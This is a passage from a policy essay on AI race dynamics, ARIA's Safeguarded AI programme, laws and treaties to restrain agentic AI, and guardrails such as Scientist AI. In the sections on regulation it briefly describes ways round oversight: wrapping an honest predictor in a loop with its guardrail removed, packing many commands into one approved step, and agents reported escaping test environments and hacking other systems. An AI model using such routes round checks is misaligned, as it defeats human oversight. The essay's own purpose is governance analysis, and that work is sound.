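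How much a player would keep after losing to mainstream AI is also uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If the loser kept 50 percent of the value instead of 10, the necessary trust would fall from 57 to 41 percent, because a player that trusted the wrong rival would lose less. They also argue that racing makes nuclear conflict more likely and gives safety research less chance to work, and they conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. In the ARIA model, both players do worse if both race than if neither does, but a player that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

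### Seeing what the other side does

Neither player in the ARIA model can check on the other or change its decision. Real developers can watch their rivals and respond, which may make it less dangerous to go first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, and *b* the rate at which its rival's development lowers it. If the risk is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety, whether the firms race or pace depends on its size:

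| Yearly disaster risk | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Pacing |

If both firms slow down, each gives up its own progress but also suffers less from its rival's, so the lower limit contains *a* − *b*. A firm that slows down alone gives up *a*, and its rival's progress harms it as much as before. For example, if *a* is 10 percent a year, *b* is 6 percent and *g* is one half, the limits are 2 and 5 percent, and either outcome is possible at a yearly risk of 3 percent. If safety research speeds up to four fifths of the top speed of AI development, the limits fall to 0.8 and 2 percent, and only pacing is possible at the same risk.

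This suggests that a Scientist AI could also help by making safety research faster, which would raise *g* even if no developer gave up its agents. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk grows steadily as AI pulls further ahead of safety research, a race can remain an equilibrium even when that research moves almost as fast as AI. The firms in their model care only about profit. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also worried about everyone else's losses.

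Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm may train a model long before releasing it, and its rival learns of the progress only on release. If safety research moves at half the top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. In the middle range of risk, pacing can last only if rivals learn of such progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models.

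This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information made the race more dangerous, because their teams learn about capabilities and then choose a safety level only once. A leader that sees a close rival therefore cuts corners to stay ahead. The firms that pace themselves can see a rival speed up and respond, and the expected response discourages rivals from speeding up. Certificates for safe systems would help most if they showed what a rival was doing early enough for others to react.

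Faster monitoring can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that suspect their rival might never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, and when it is high, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so when trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

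Detection can also bring a penalty. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share the income from their AI products in proportion to their speed, and a team caught developing unsafely earns nothing in that round. If one of five teams skips precautions and works 1.5 times as fast, its share rises from 20 percent to 1.5/5.5, or about 27 percent, so a 27 percent chance of getting caught wipes out the gain. If skipping precautions made it three times as fast, the chance would have to be 53 percent, so a larger safety tax requires more reliable detection. These calculations leave out the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, both of which would call for stricter enforcement.

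### ARIA's change of course

ARIA stopped pursuing the consensus before anyone could find out whether it would bring rivals together. In November 2025 the agency cancelled the machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations for four or five models in a row. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon "come online" without its help.

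ARIA made the decision quickly. Applications for the strand's main funding were about to close, and Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the teams. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its mathematical tools.

Faster AI progress isn't evidence that the game was wrong. But the strand that was meant to demonstrate a competitive certified controller was cancelled, so sceptical rivals have less reason to raise their estimate of what a safe design would earn. Dalrymple also said in the ARIA interview that frontier developers could use the open-source tools to train their next models, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. The tools may therefore improve mainstream AI as well as its safer competitor.

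In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead try to speed up improvements in societal resilience. The agency gave no figures for this judgement, and the new thesis has no game-theory appendix. By then Nora Ammann, formerly the programme's technical specialist, was its director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser.

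The original model has no deadline for reaching agreement, which may be its most serious omission. Faster AI progress could make proofs easier to produce, which would shorten the safer path and make cooperation more attractive. But faster progress would also leave less time to persuade every serious competitor before one of them builds something dangerous. ARIA's programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027, so even after a convincing demonstration near the end, others would have to do the diplomacy. ARIA still hopes that working examples will change what researchers, governments and standards bodies believe is possible, but it no longer assumes that an agreement will follow.

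The 2024 plan also included resilience, but only after rivals had agreed to cooperate. ARIA now wants to strengthen society without waiting for an agreement. Whether that can replace an agreement is uncertain, but it would change the payoffs. Suppose better defences cut the accident risk of mainstream AI from 50 to 30 percent. Each player's payoff from a race would rise from 0.275 to 0.385, so a world without an agreement would be better off than before. But 30 percent is below the 34 percent threshold, so each player would prefer mainstream AI even if it were certain that the other would choose the safe design.

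## Restraining agentic AI by law

A law could stop a developer that would choose mainstream AI even if its rivals held back. In a Stag Hunt, where developers would hold back if they trusted one another to do the same, a law could create that trust. But for a non-agentic end state to last, the law would have to keep everyone from running a highly capable agent without adequate safeguards, including companies that use agents only in-house, armed forces, and anyone with a downloaded model. For a proof-gated end state, it would have to keep everyone from running a powerful system without a valid proof.

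### Defining an agent

Legislators would first have to define what they were restricting clearly enough for a court to decide whether a particular system broke the law. This is difficult because agency comes in degrees. A simple ban on machines that act without approval would cover thermostats and aircraft autopilots.

A statute could narrow the ban by using the three-part account of agency in the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, and apply only to systems that have a lot of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Software that can only drive a car would then be exempt. Examiners could measure intelligence with tests and read a system's affordances off its list of permissions, but goals would be much harder to establish. By the proposal's standard, a classifier trained only to match its data has no goals, but one that gives a class of answers twice the weight of another has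 a preference. For example, a program that reads X-rays would have a preference if its makers had counted every missed tumour twice.

A system without goals can also become part of a system that has them, as when a short program runs Scientist AI in a loop, carrying out each answer and feeding back the result. The program supplies the goal, the power to act and the memory, which Scientist AI does not keep between questions, while Scientist AI supplies the intelligence. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could do this by accident, so a rule that punished only deliberate conversion would miss some cases.

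One critic of the proposal noted that although a chess engine counts as goal-directed, someone could train an AI merely to classify chess moves by quality, and then play whichever move it rates highest. Using the ratings to choose moves turns the classifier into a player without changing anything inside it. Even if every rating were honest, the resulting system would still play to win. If a typical position offers 30 legal moves, a program needs 30 ratings to choose one, or 1,200 ratings for a game of 40 moves.

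Defenders of the distinction reply that training matters more than use. An agent trained on results learns to produce whatever outputs achieve them, and may change its outputs if people try to interfere. The classifier gives the same ratings however people use them, so it wouldn't deliberately misjudge a position to avoid being switched off. This is a good reason to prefer agents built from honest predictors to agents trained on results. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because a criminal can still get an agent's work from an honest predictor by removing the guardrail and asking for each next step.

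A rule on models alone would miss this. An inspector could correctly find that a predictor had no goals and approve it, and a customer could turn it into an agent the same day. For example, a draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially changes its parameters, as the developer of the new model. Someone who only writes the loop changes no parameters, so that clause would not make them a developer.

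### Where a rule could apply

A law could regulate how developers train AI, which systems they deploy, what running systems may do, or how much computing power goes into them.

| Rule on | Example | Does it catch a predictor in a loop? | What inspectors need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No rewards for results in the outside world | No | Training code and records |
| Deployment | No release without approval | Only if the approval limits later uses | Test results, including those of models used in-house |
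| Permissions | No unattended payments or software installation by highly capable AI | Yes | Every place where such a system runs |
| Computing power | Extra duties above a set amount of training computation | Only if the predictor itself was above the limit | Data centres and chip sales |

The rule on permissions comes closest to what a non-agentic end state needs, because it covers the whole running system, but it would need careful drafting. Suppose the law let a highly capable AI take at most ten steps in the outside world before a person had to approve the next one. A developer could pack a thousand commands into a single step, or pay someone to approve every step without checking. Limits on effects, such as caps on spending, would be harder to dodge. But if each copy of an agent could spend £500 a day, a company with 1,000 copies could spend £500,000 a day, so the limit would have to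 apply to the operator rather than to each copy.

Enforcement is the larger problem with permissions, since anyone with access to a good model could break the rule at home. A company that hosts a model could watch for loops. An account that sends 1,200 similar questions, each containing the outcome of the last, is probably running one. But the company would have to read much of its customers' private business, and monitoring works only while the company controls the computers that run the model.

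Computing power is much easier to check. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for such agreements and found that most rely on it. The usual measure is the number of basic arithmetic operations used in training, which tends to rise with a model's ability. Chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count them and deny people access to them.

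The limit on computation needs frequent revision, though. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years developers could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁵ would not cover the new model. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite want the limit reviewed every couple of months.

A limit on computing power also treats an agent and a predictor of the same size alike. Scientist AI's designers expect it to become safer with more computing power, which the limit would restrict. To favour the safer design, lawmakers would have to exempt it, which would require the definition of agency that the limit was meant to avoid. The limit would not cover the loop itself, because the loop takes almost no training computation.

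A workable law would therefore probably combine several rules. The regulator could use computing power to decide which models to examine, and then license each one, with conditions on its training and on what customers may let it do.

### Inspecting companies

Before granting such a licence, a regulator would have to judge whether a model was safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe the tests for safety as immature. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every way an AI might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

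The tests give better evidence that a weak model is safe than that a strong one is dangerous. A model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that can may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Several treaty proposals require developers to prove safety. Regulators may then hold back many harmless models, but many risky ones will pass if the government has to prove danger instead.

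Inspectorates also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, which is few enough for the government to do the testing itself. A permissions rule could involve millions of users, too many for any inspectorate to visit.

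### Controlling and locking chips

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a dispute from December 2026 suggests how hard it is to enforce even this comparatively simple rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, over allegations that a customer, Megaspeed, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. One senator pressed him on his claim earlier that year to have counted every chip that went to Megaspeed. A treaty on AI would require inspectors to keep count of the chips in every country and find out what people were running on them.

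Tegmark and Omohundro want the chips themselves to enforce the rule by refusing to run any code that lacks a proof of compliance. Some of the hardware this needs already exists. Apple's devices contain a sealed-off section of the chip for storing secret keys, Intel has sold something similar, and certain secure devices erase their keys when they detect tampering. This hardware protects secrets, but none of it checks a proof that an AI program is safe.

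The rest is only a proposal, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some of its components don't exist yet. They leave future researchers to develop a formal theory of such hardware and to prove that its sensors would detect every physically possible attack. A chip might need to monitor temperature, pressure, radiation and electric fields, among other things, and it might destroy part of itself when someone interferes with it. Self-destruction would protect the rule, but it would also let a saboteur disable a data centre by setting off the sensors.

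Chips sold before the mandate would have no locks. If the total number of chips ever sold doubled every year, unlocked chips would make up only an eighth of the total three years after the mandate. But those that hadn't worn out could still run everything they ran on the day the law took effect. Governments would have to buy them back, register them, or hope that newer AI needed more computing power than the old chips could provide.

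Locked chips could also fail to catch someone turning a predictor into an agent. The predictor might run in a locked data centre, with a valid proof that it only returns probabilities, while the loop that calls it and acts on its answers runs on an old laptop. To stop this, the specification would have to rule out answers that could help an outside program do harm, which is as hard to write down as a rule for dealing fairly with suppliers.

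### Models anyone can download

Inspection and licensing work best while a model stays on its developer's computers. Some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy. The developer can't monitor those copies or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards.

Weights also leak. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked the weights within a week. By their account, an anonymous hacker quickly altered another open model into "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity. The hacker could do this without anyone's permission, though Chaos-GPT was far too weak to achieve its goal.

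Downloadable models limit what a law on the leading companies can achieve. If the best downloadable model trails the leading one by a year, and only the leading companies stop at some level of ability, the makers of downloadable models will pass that level about a year later. A permanent rule therefore has to cover those makers too, in every country where they work.

A law restraining agentic AI would also have to cover the safe design. Even if a downloadable Scientist AI were perfectly honest, anyone with a copy could switch off its guardrail and turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Keeping AI non-agentic in the long term therefore seems to require restrictions on publishing strong predictors as well as strong agents, unless society could withstand the agents people made from the predictors. Such restrictions fit Bengio and colleagues' call for security around the system, but they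 fit less well with the hope that Scientist AI would give every country a share of the benefits, because countries without their own copy would depend on whoever hosted one.

Without Tegmark and Omohundro's locked chips, the main option is to forbid publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. A bill in Congress could have that effect without mentioning publication. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Developers cannot do this to copies on strangers' computers, so if the duty extended to those copies, nobody could lawfully release the weights of a covered model.

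### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws and proposals restricts agency as such or requires a mathematical proof of safety before deployment. Several would make developers show that a model meets a weaker standard.

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes to carry systemic risk. These duties are the same for predictors and agents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Act may not fully cover in-house use. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed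 that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that a research exemption put such testing beyond the Act's reach, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, though some states have acted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions a frontier safety bill that Illinois passed in 2026. The federal government has influenced releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then received clearance for a broad release in July. The Institute for Law & AI considers the legal basis for such interventions doubtful and wants legislation to replace them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House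 has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Three serious federal proposals were under consideration in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version relied on disclosure. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists reports on each new model's capabilities and risks, reports of serious incidents, licensed outside verifiers, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The text of that version, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), defined catastrophic risk by its results (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in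 damage). This definition does not depend on what counts as an agent. It would also cover harm from a predictor in a loop, if somebody foresaw the harm.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system that requires approval before an advanced model is released. Provably safe systems need a similar requirement, but the act would not make applicants supply a proof.

Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. Testing before internal use would close one gap in a rule that applies only at deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office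 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to restricting agency. CAISI could make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict one use of agents inside frontier companies, but it would not affect an agent that runs a customer's accounts. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost immediately. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor.

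An earlier Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, refers to agency more directly. It would bar developers from deploying advanced systems until they had complied with a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The text on congress.wiki would require officials to report on "autonomous decisionmaking", scheming and self-replication in the systems they test, and to recommend licensing rules. The bill would therefore have officials study autonomy, but it leaves any restriction to a later law. MIRI's commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the bill also allows officials to consider nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

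Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence outright, which would restrict AI by its ability rather than its agency. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators did not expect his proposal or the other Senate bills to advance.

China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). China has not yet published the rules. The standards could include limits on autonomous action, but the announcement did not commit China to any such limits.

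The international statements are weaker still. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

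| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Restricts agency as such? | What developers must show before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No | No proof or general licence; the Commission can restrict market access |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No | Disclosure and outside verification, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | No | Enough to win the regulator's approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No, but could require human oversight at frontier companies | That the model meets government standards |
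| China's plans | Announced | Not so far | Standards still to come |
| UN call | Request to governments | No | Nothing yet |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as drafted, the United States would have inspectors with access, standards and a power to refuse approval, which is much of what a licensing regime needs. Legislators would still have to add a rule on what people may build around an approved model, which is the part that matters most to a non-agentic end state.

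### Treaty proposals

AI developers work in several countries, so a national law would not cover all of them. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed in 2025 set one or more limits on training computation.

| Proposed limit (operations) | Proposed by | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Regulation begins |
| 10²³ | Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
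| 10²⁴ | Miotti and Wasil | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | Regulation begins |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge | Nobody may develop models |

The lowest and highest proposed thresholds for regulation differ by a factor of 10,000. Bilge's ban would begin at only two and a half times the EU's threshold for extra duties, so many models that are legal in Europe would become illegal everywhere. The ban would also cover a Scientist AI of that size.

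Scholefield and colleagues propose a more flexible treaty. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit each model above a limit on computation, along with the company's security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Because the auditors would judge risk case by case, they could treat a predictor more leniently than an agent, though they would still have to rely on today's tests.

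In September 2026 Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, asked for something similar with a heavier burden on developers. They would have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy, hold a licence, and carry liability insurance. He also wanted international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design. A week earlier he had called autonomous action the central threat, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), but he asked the Council to forbid any system that could cause large-scale harm, whether or not it was an agent. That rule would cover a converted predictor, and a country could accept it without accepting his views on agency. But his proposal leaves the experts to decide what counts as demonstrating safety, and governments have not agreed on what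 does.

Comparisons with nuclear arms control are common. Bengio made one, and Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports another. The comparison works best for large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. It works badly for model weights that fit on a portable drive, and worse for an agent loop that a programmer can write in an hour.

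### The case against restriction

Restricting agents would delay any benefits they could bring. Suppose agents would deliver a medical treatment two years early, and the treatment saves 100,000 lives a year. Without agents, 200,000 more people would die. With about 8 billion people alive, a restriction would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0025 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but agents might speed up many treatments. For a thousand such treatments, the restriction would have to cut the chance by more than 2.5 percentage points, or 1.25 if non-agentic AI delivered half of them just as fast.

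The benefits of agentic AI don't rule out restricting it, but they make it important that the restriction works. A rule that careful companies obeyed and reckless ones evaded could lose most of the lives that agentic AI would save, while removing little of the risk. It might even add to the risk by putting the reckless companies ahead. Because it is hard to detect agent loops, count chips and recall released weights, this is a serious objection to any broad ban that governments could enforce in 2026. It is a weaker objection to licensing a handful of frontier companies, whose models inspectors can find.

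The objection that such laws concentrate power becomes stronger as enforcement improves. If only one joint laboratory may build the strongest AI, nobody else may lawfully develop a comparable AI to resist whoever controls it. If every powerful chip obeys a safety specification, whoever can change the specification can decide what those chips may run. Tegmark and Omohundro foresee this and propose fixed rules for changing the rules, such as a voting procedure built into the hardware, but someone would still have to choose the voters. They also warn that companies have become good at capturing their regulators, and a licensing office would be an obvious target.

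Bengio and colleagues make an argument in their 2025 proposal that supports this worry, although they use it against superintelligent AI. They observe that agreements tend to last while each side can still hurt the other, and that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally ended badly for the weaker group. Downloadable models are one of the few things that keep a small country or company from depending entirely on those leading in AI, and an effective restriction would take these models away.

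Leaving agents unrestricted could concentrate power too, if one company or country won the race and kept the result to itself. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio listed concentrated power, misuse and loss of control as reasons for countries to cooperate. A licensing system with many members, public rules and a right of appeal would probably spread power more widely than a single winner would. Informal approval by one government, as with GPT-5.6, offers fewer of these protections.

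Agentic AI is hardest to restrain by law in the armed forces. A treaty that exempted them would leave the most capable agents with the institutions best placed to misuse them. Without an exemption, each government would have to let foreign inspectors examine its most secret computers, or trust that its rivals had given up their agents without being able to check.

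## Routes that do not need a general restriction

A safe design could succeed even if agents stay legal and governments can never inspect every army, data centre and laptop. It could win the customers who care most about reliability, supervise the agents that other companies build, or help society withstand those agents. None of these routes requires a treaty, because a buyer can act without waiting for its rivals. But each route depends on someone buying or installing the product, and those with the most reason to do so are often not the ones running the most dangerous AI.

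### Customers who pay for reliability

Customers that can't tolerate failure, such as power companies, might choose a system with a proof over a more capable one without a proof. ARIA (2024) planned its application projects for such customers and invited product developers and end users to apply. It offered £5.4 million to ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million.

The electricity industry offers some evidence of demand for safety guarantees. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* describes a project on AI that coordinates devices at the edge of the grid, such as batteries and car chargers. Researchers have worked on such methods for years, but the project team says grid operators and the firms that pool these devices have not adopted the methods because they lack safety guarantees. The team has a reason to say this because it proposes to supply the guarantees, so the same statement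 from an operator would be stronger evidence.

The project has not yet led to actual use. The main outputs listed in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* are research results, including a new method for coordinating large numbers of devices and work on how AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency. The team also planned to make its software work with ARIA's gatekeeper, but ARIA cancelled the strand that was to develop the general version of the gatekeeper.

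In medicine, the start-up HASH seems closest to having customers. It is working with industrial partners on drug supply chains, in what it describes as a pilot. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, told ARIA (2026) that progress over the next year would mean moving from technical foundations to real-world applications. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists a project with the drug company AstraZeneca that runs until November 2027. In aviation, the nearest precedent is the HACMS helicopter, but those proofs concerned the security of its software, not the decisions of an AI pilot.

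ARIA's programme page mentions no certified AI controller in commercial service. ARIA has dropped the £8.4 million second phase, though the first-phase projects will finish and a few may get extensions.

Demand for proofs also depends on who pays when something goes wrong. Take two grid controllers, with invented figures. The unproven one saves its operator £20 million a year but has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a blackout that does £3 billion of damage. The certified one saves only £12 million, and its chance of causing the blackout is 0.01 percent. If the operator has to pay a share *s* of the damage, the controllers are worth, in millions of pounds a year,

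unproven: 20 − 30*s*

certified: 12 − 0.3*s*.

An operator that pays for all the damage expects to lose £10 million a year with the unproven controller and to gain £11.7 million with the certified one. If it pays for only a tenth of the damage, it expects to gain £17 million with the unproven controller and about £12 million with the certified one, so it buys the unproven one and its customers carry most of the risk. The certified controller is more profitable only if the operator pays for more than about 27 percent of the damage. A liability law could therefore create a market for proofs without defining an agent or mentioning AI.

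Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows. A company worth £5 billion could pay for only a thousandth of a £5 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized disasters, because the insurer would charge for the risk every year and might offer a lower premium to a customer with a safety proof. But the insurer would first have to judge whether the proof's model of the world was accurate enough.

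ARIA's May 2026 thesis says that a proof's worth depends on who is "willing to act on it", and gives the example of a regulator accepting a company's safety case. Getting that acceptance is harder if the company wants to keep its design secret, so ARIA wants ways to check a certificate without seeing the confidential information behind it.

Public procurement may be the simplest way to create demand. A state-owned grid or a health service could require a proof in its next tender, and the rule would bind only companies that wanted the contract. ARIA is working on supply. In its current cybersecurity call, it promises teams support towards real-world adoption, and in an earlier round it judged applicants partly on whether they could bring their work into large-scale use. ARIA's support gives buyers more to choose from but doesn't commit anyone to buy.

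### What those sales would change at the frontier

Even if certified systems won all these markets, the effect on the leading AI developers might be small. ARIA looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

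A bigger problem than the difference in size is that a certified controller takes no sales away from the companies that build agents if grid operators were never going to buy uncertified AI. It might even increase those companies' sales, because ARIA wants "fleets of AI agents" to write the models and proofs, and many users would probably rent those agents from the leading developers.

ARIA originally hoped for a more direct effect from the application projects, which were supposed to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. That could have mattered a great deal if developers had kept their most dangerous models from the public and needed a safer way to earn money from them. But ARIA now considers this hope falsified, because AI that people can use for serious harm as well as good has become openly available.

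Successful products could still influence regulators. An official who had seen a certified controller run a grid for two years could ask why an AI company shouldn't have to prove anything about its agents. The company could reasonably answer that a general assistant's conduct is much harder to specify than a grid's frequency. The precedent would be more persuasive for narrow products, such as an agent that only moves money between accounts.

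### A guardrail on someone else's agent

A guardrail works on the agents themselves, so it could reduce the danger from frontier AI more directly than a certified grid controller could. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail, and the systems it supervises could include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The agent keeps its full ability on every action the guardrail allows, so the safety tax consists of the delay, the cost of the extra computing, and the harmless actions that the guardrail blocks by mistake.

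LawZero gave no figures for any of these when it recommended Scientist AI as a monitor in July 2026, so the following numbers are illustrative. The agent from the earlier example takes 200 steps of one minute each. Each check takes three seconds, and a person spends ten minutes resolving the error whenever the guardrail wrongly blocks a step.

| Steps checked | Share of harmless steps blocked | Average time added | Chance of finishing without a wrong block |
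|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 1 percent | 30 min | 13 percent |
| All 200 | 0.1 percent | 12 min | 82 percent |
| The 10 riskiest | 1 percent | 1.5 min | 90 percent |

Even the worst case adds only 15 percent to the time, whereas human approval of every step made the task 11 times as long. Wrong blocks account for 20 of the 30 minutes. They will also be the hardest part of the delay to reduce, because faster computers can speed up the checks but not the person who reviews a blocked step. If the agent became ten times as fast and the guardrail didn't improve, the same 30 minutes would make the task two and a half times as long as it would be without the guardrail.

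The computing cost of a guardrail depends on its size. A check that uses a tenth as much computing as the step it examines raises the bill by 10 percent, and one that uses the same amount doubles it. A bank moving large sums might not mind the extra cost, but a company selling cheap customer support probably would.

A tax this low makes adoption plausible but not certain. Be Giant says the aim is to give control to the people who use and deploy AI rather than to the few companies that build it. This suggests that guardrails could spread without the developers' help. For example, a bank that rents an agent could place a guardrail between the agent and the bank's payment system, and it would have good reason to because it would bear the cost of a mistaken transfer.

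Like the grid operator that bears only a tenth of the damage from a blackout, the bank has less reason to pay for protecting strangers. If the bank chooses the guardrail and sets its threshold, it may prefer a product that catches bad payments and rarely interferes with anything else. LawZero would also have to compete with any monitor that a developer supplied with the agent, and persuade customers that an independent one was worth the extra money.

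Customers also can't put a guardrail on agents they never see. A developer may use its newest model in-house for months before selling it, including for research on the next model. Only the developer can install a guardrail on that in-house use, and the developer would have to accept refusals that slowed its most valuable work. Someone who wants to use an agent to commit a crime can also download a model and run it without the guardrail.

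Partial adoption would still be worth having. In the invented example, five developers each posed a 2 percent yearly risk, for a total of 9.6 percent. If all five installed a guardrail that removed nine tenths of a developer's risk, the total would fall to about 1 percent. If two refused, it would be about 4.5 percent, most of it from those two. That is less than half the original risk, achieved without a treaty. The benefit would shrink if the two that refused used their lower costs to take business from the other three.

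There is little evidence yet on what developers will do, because LawZero has no finished guardrail for them to accept or refuse.

### Making society harder to attack

ARIA's current plan assumes that powerful agents will exist and that some people will misuse them. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA argues that when nobody can verify software as fast as AI writes it, society suffers preventable security failures and goes without useful AI that nobody dares to trust. If AI can also write proofs, defenders could rebuild critical systems to a standard that was once far too expensive.

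The thesis starts with cybersecurity because AI is making attackers more capable and because HACMS had already shown that formally verified software could hold off skilled hackers. In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He told ARIA that power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data along dedicated wires but now use the internet, which gives attackers a way in. A verified firewall could restore some of that isolation. ARIA later wants to move on to computer chips, medical devices and the control of physical systems.

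Defence avoids much of the Stag Hunt problem that competitors face, because a water company that secures its pumps is better off whatever anyone else does. Its protection is worth more when AI developers are more reckless. Defence therefore doesn't need the trust between rivals that Dalrymple's original plan required.

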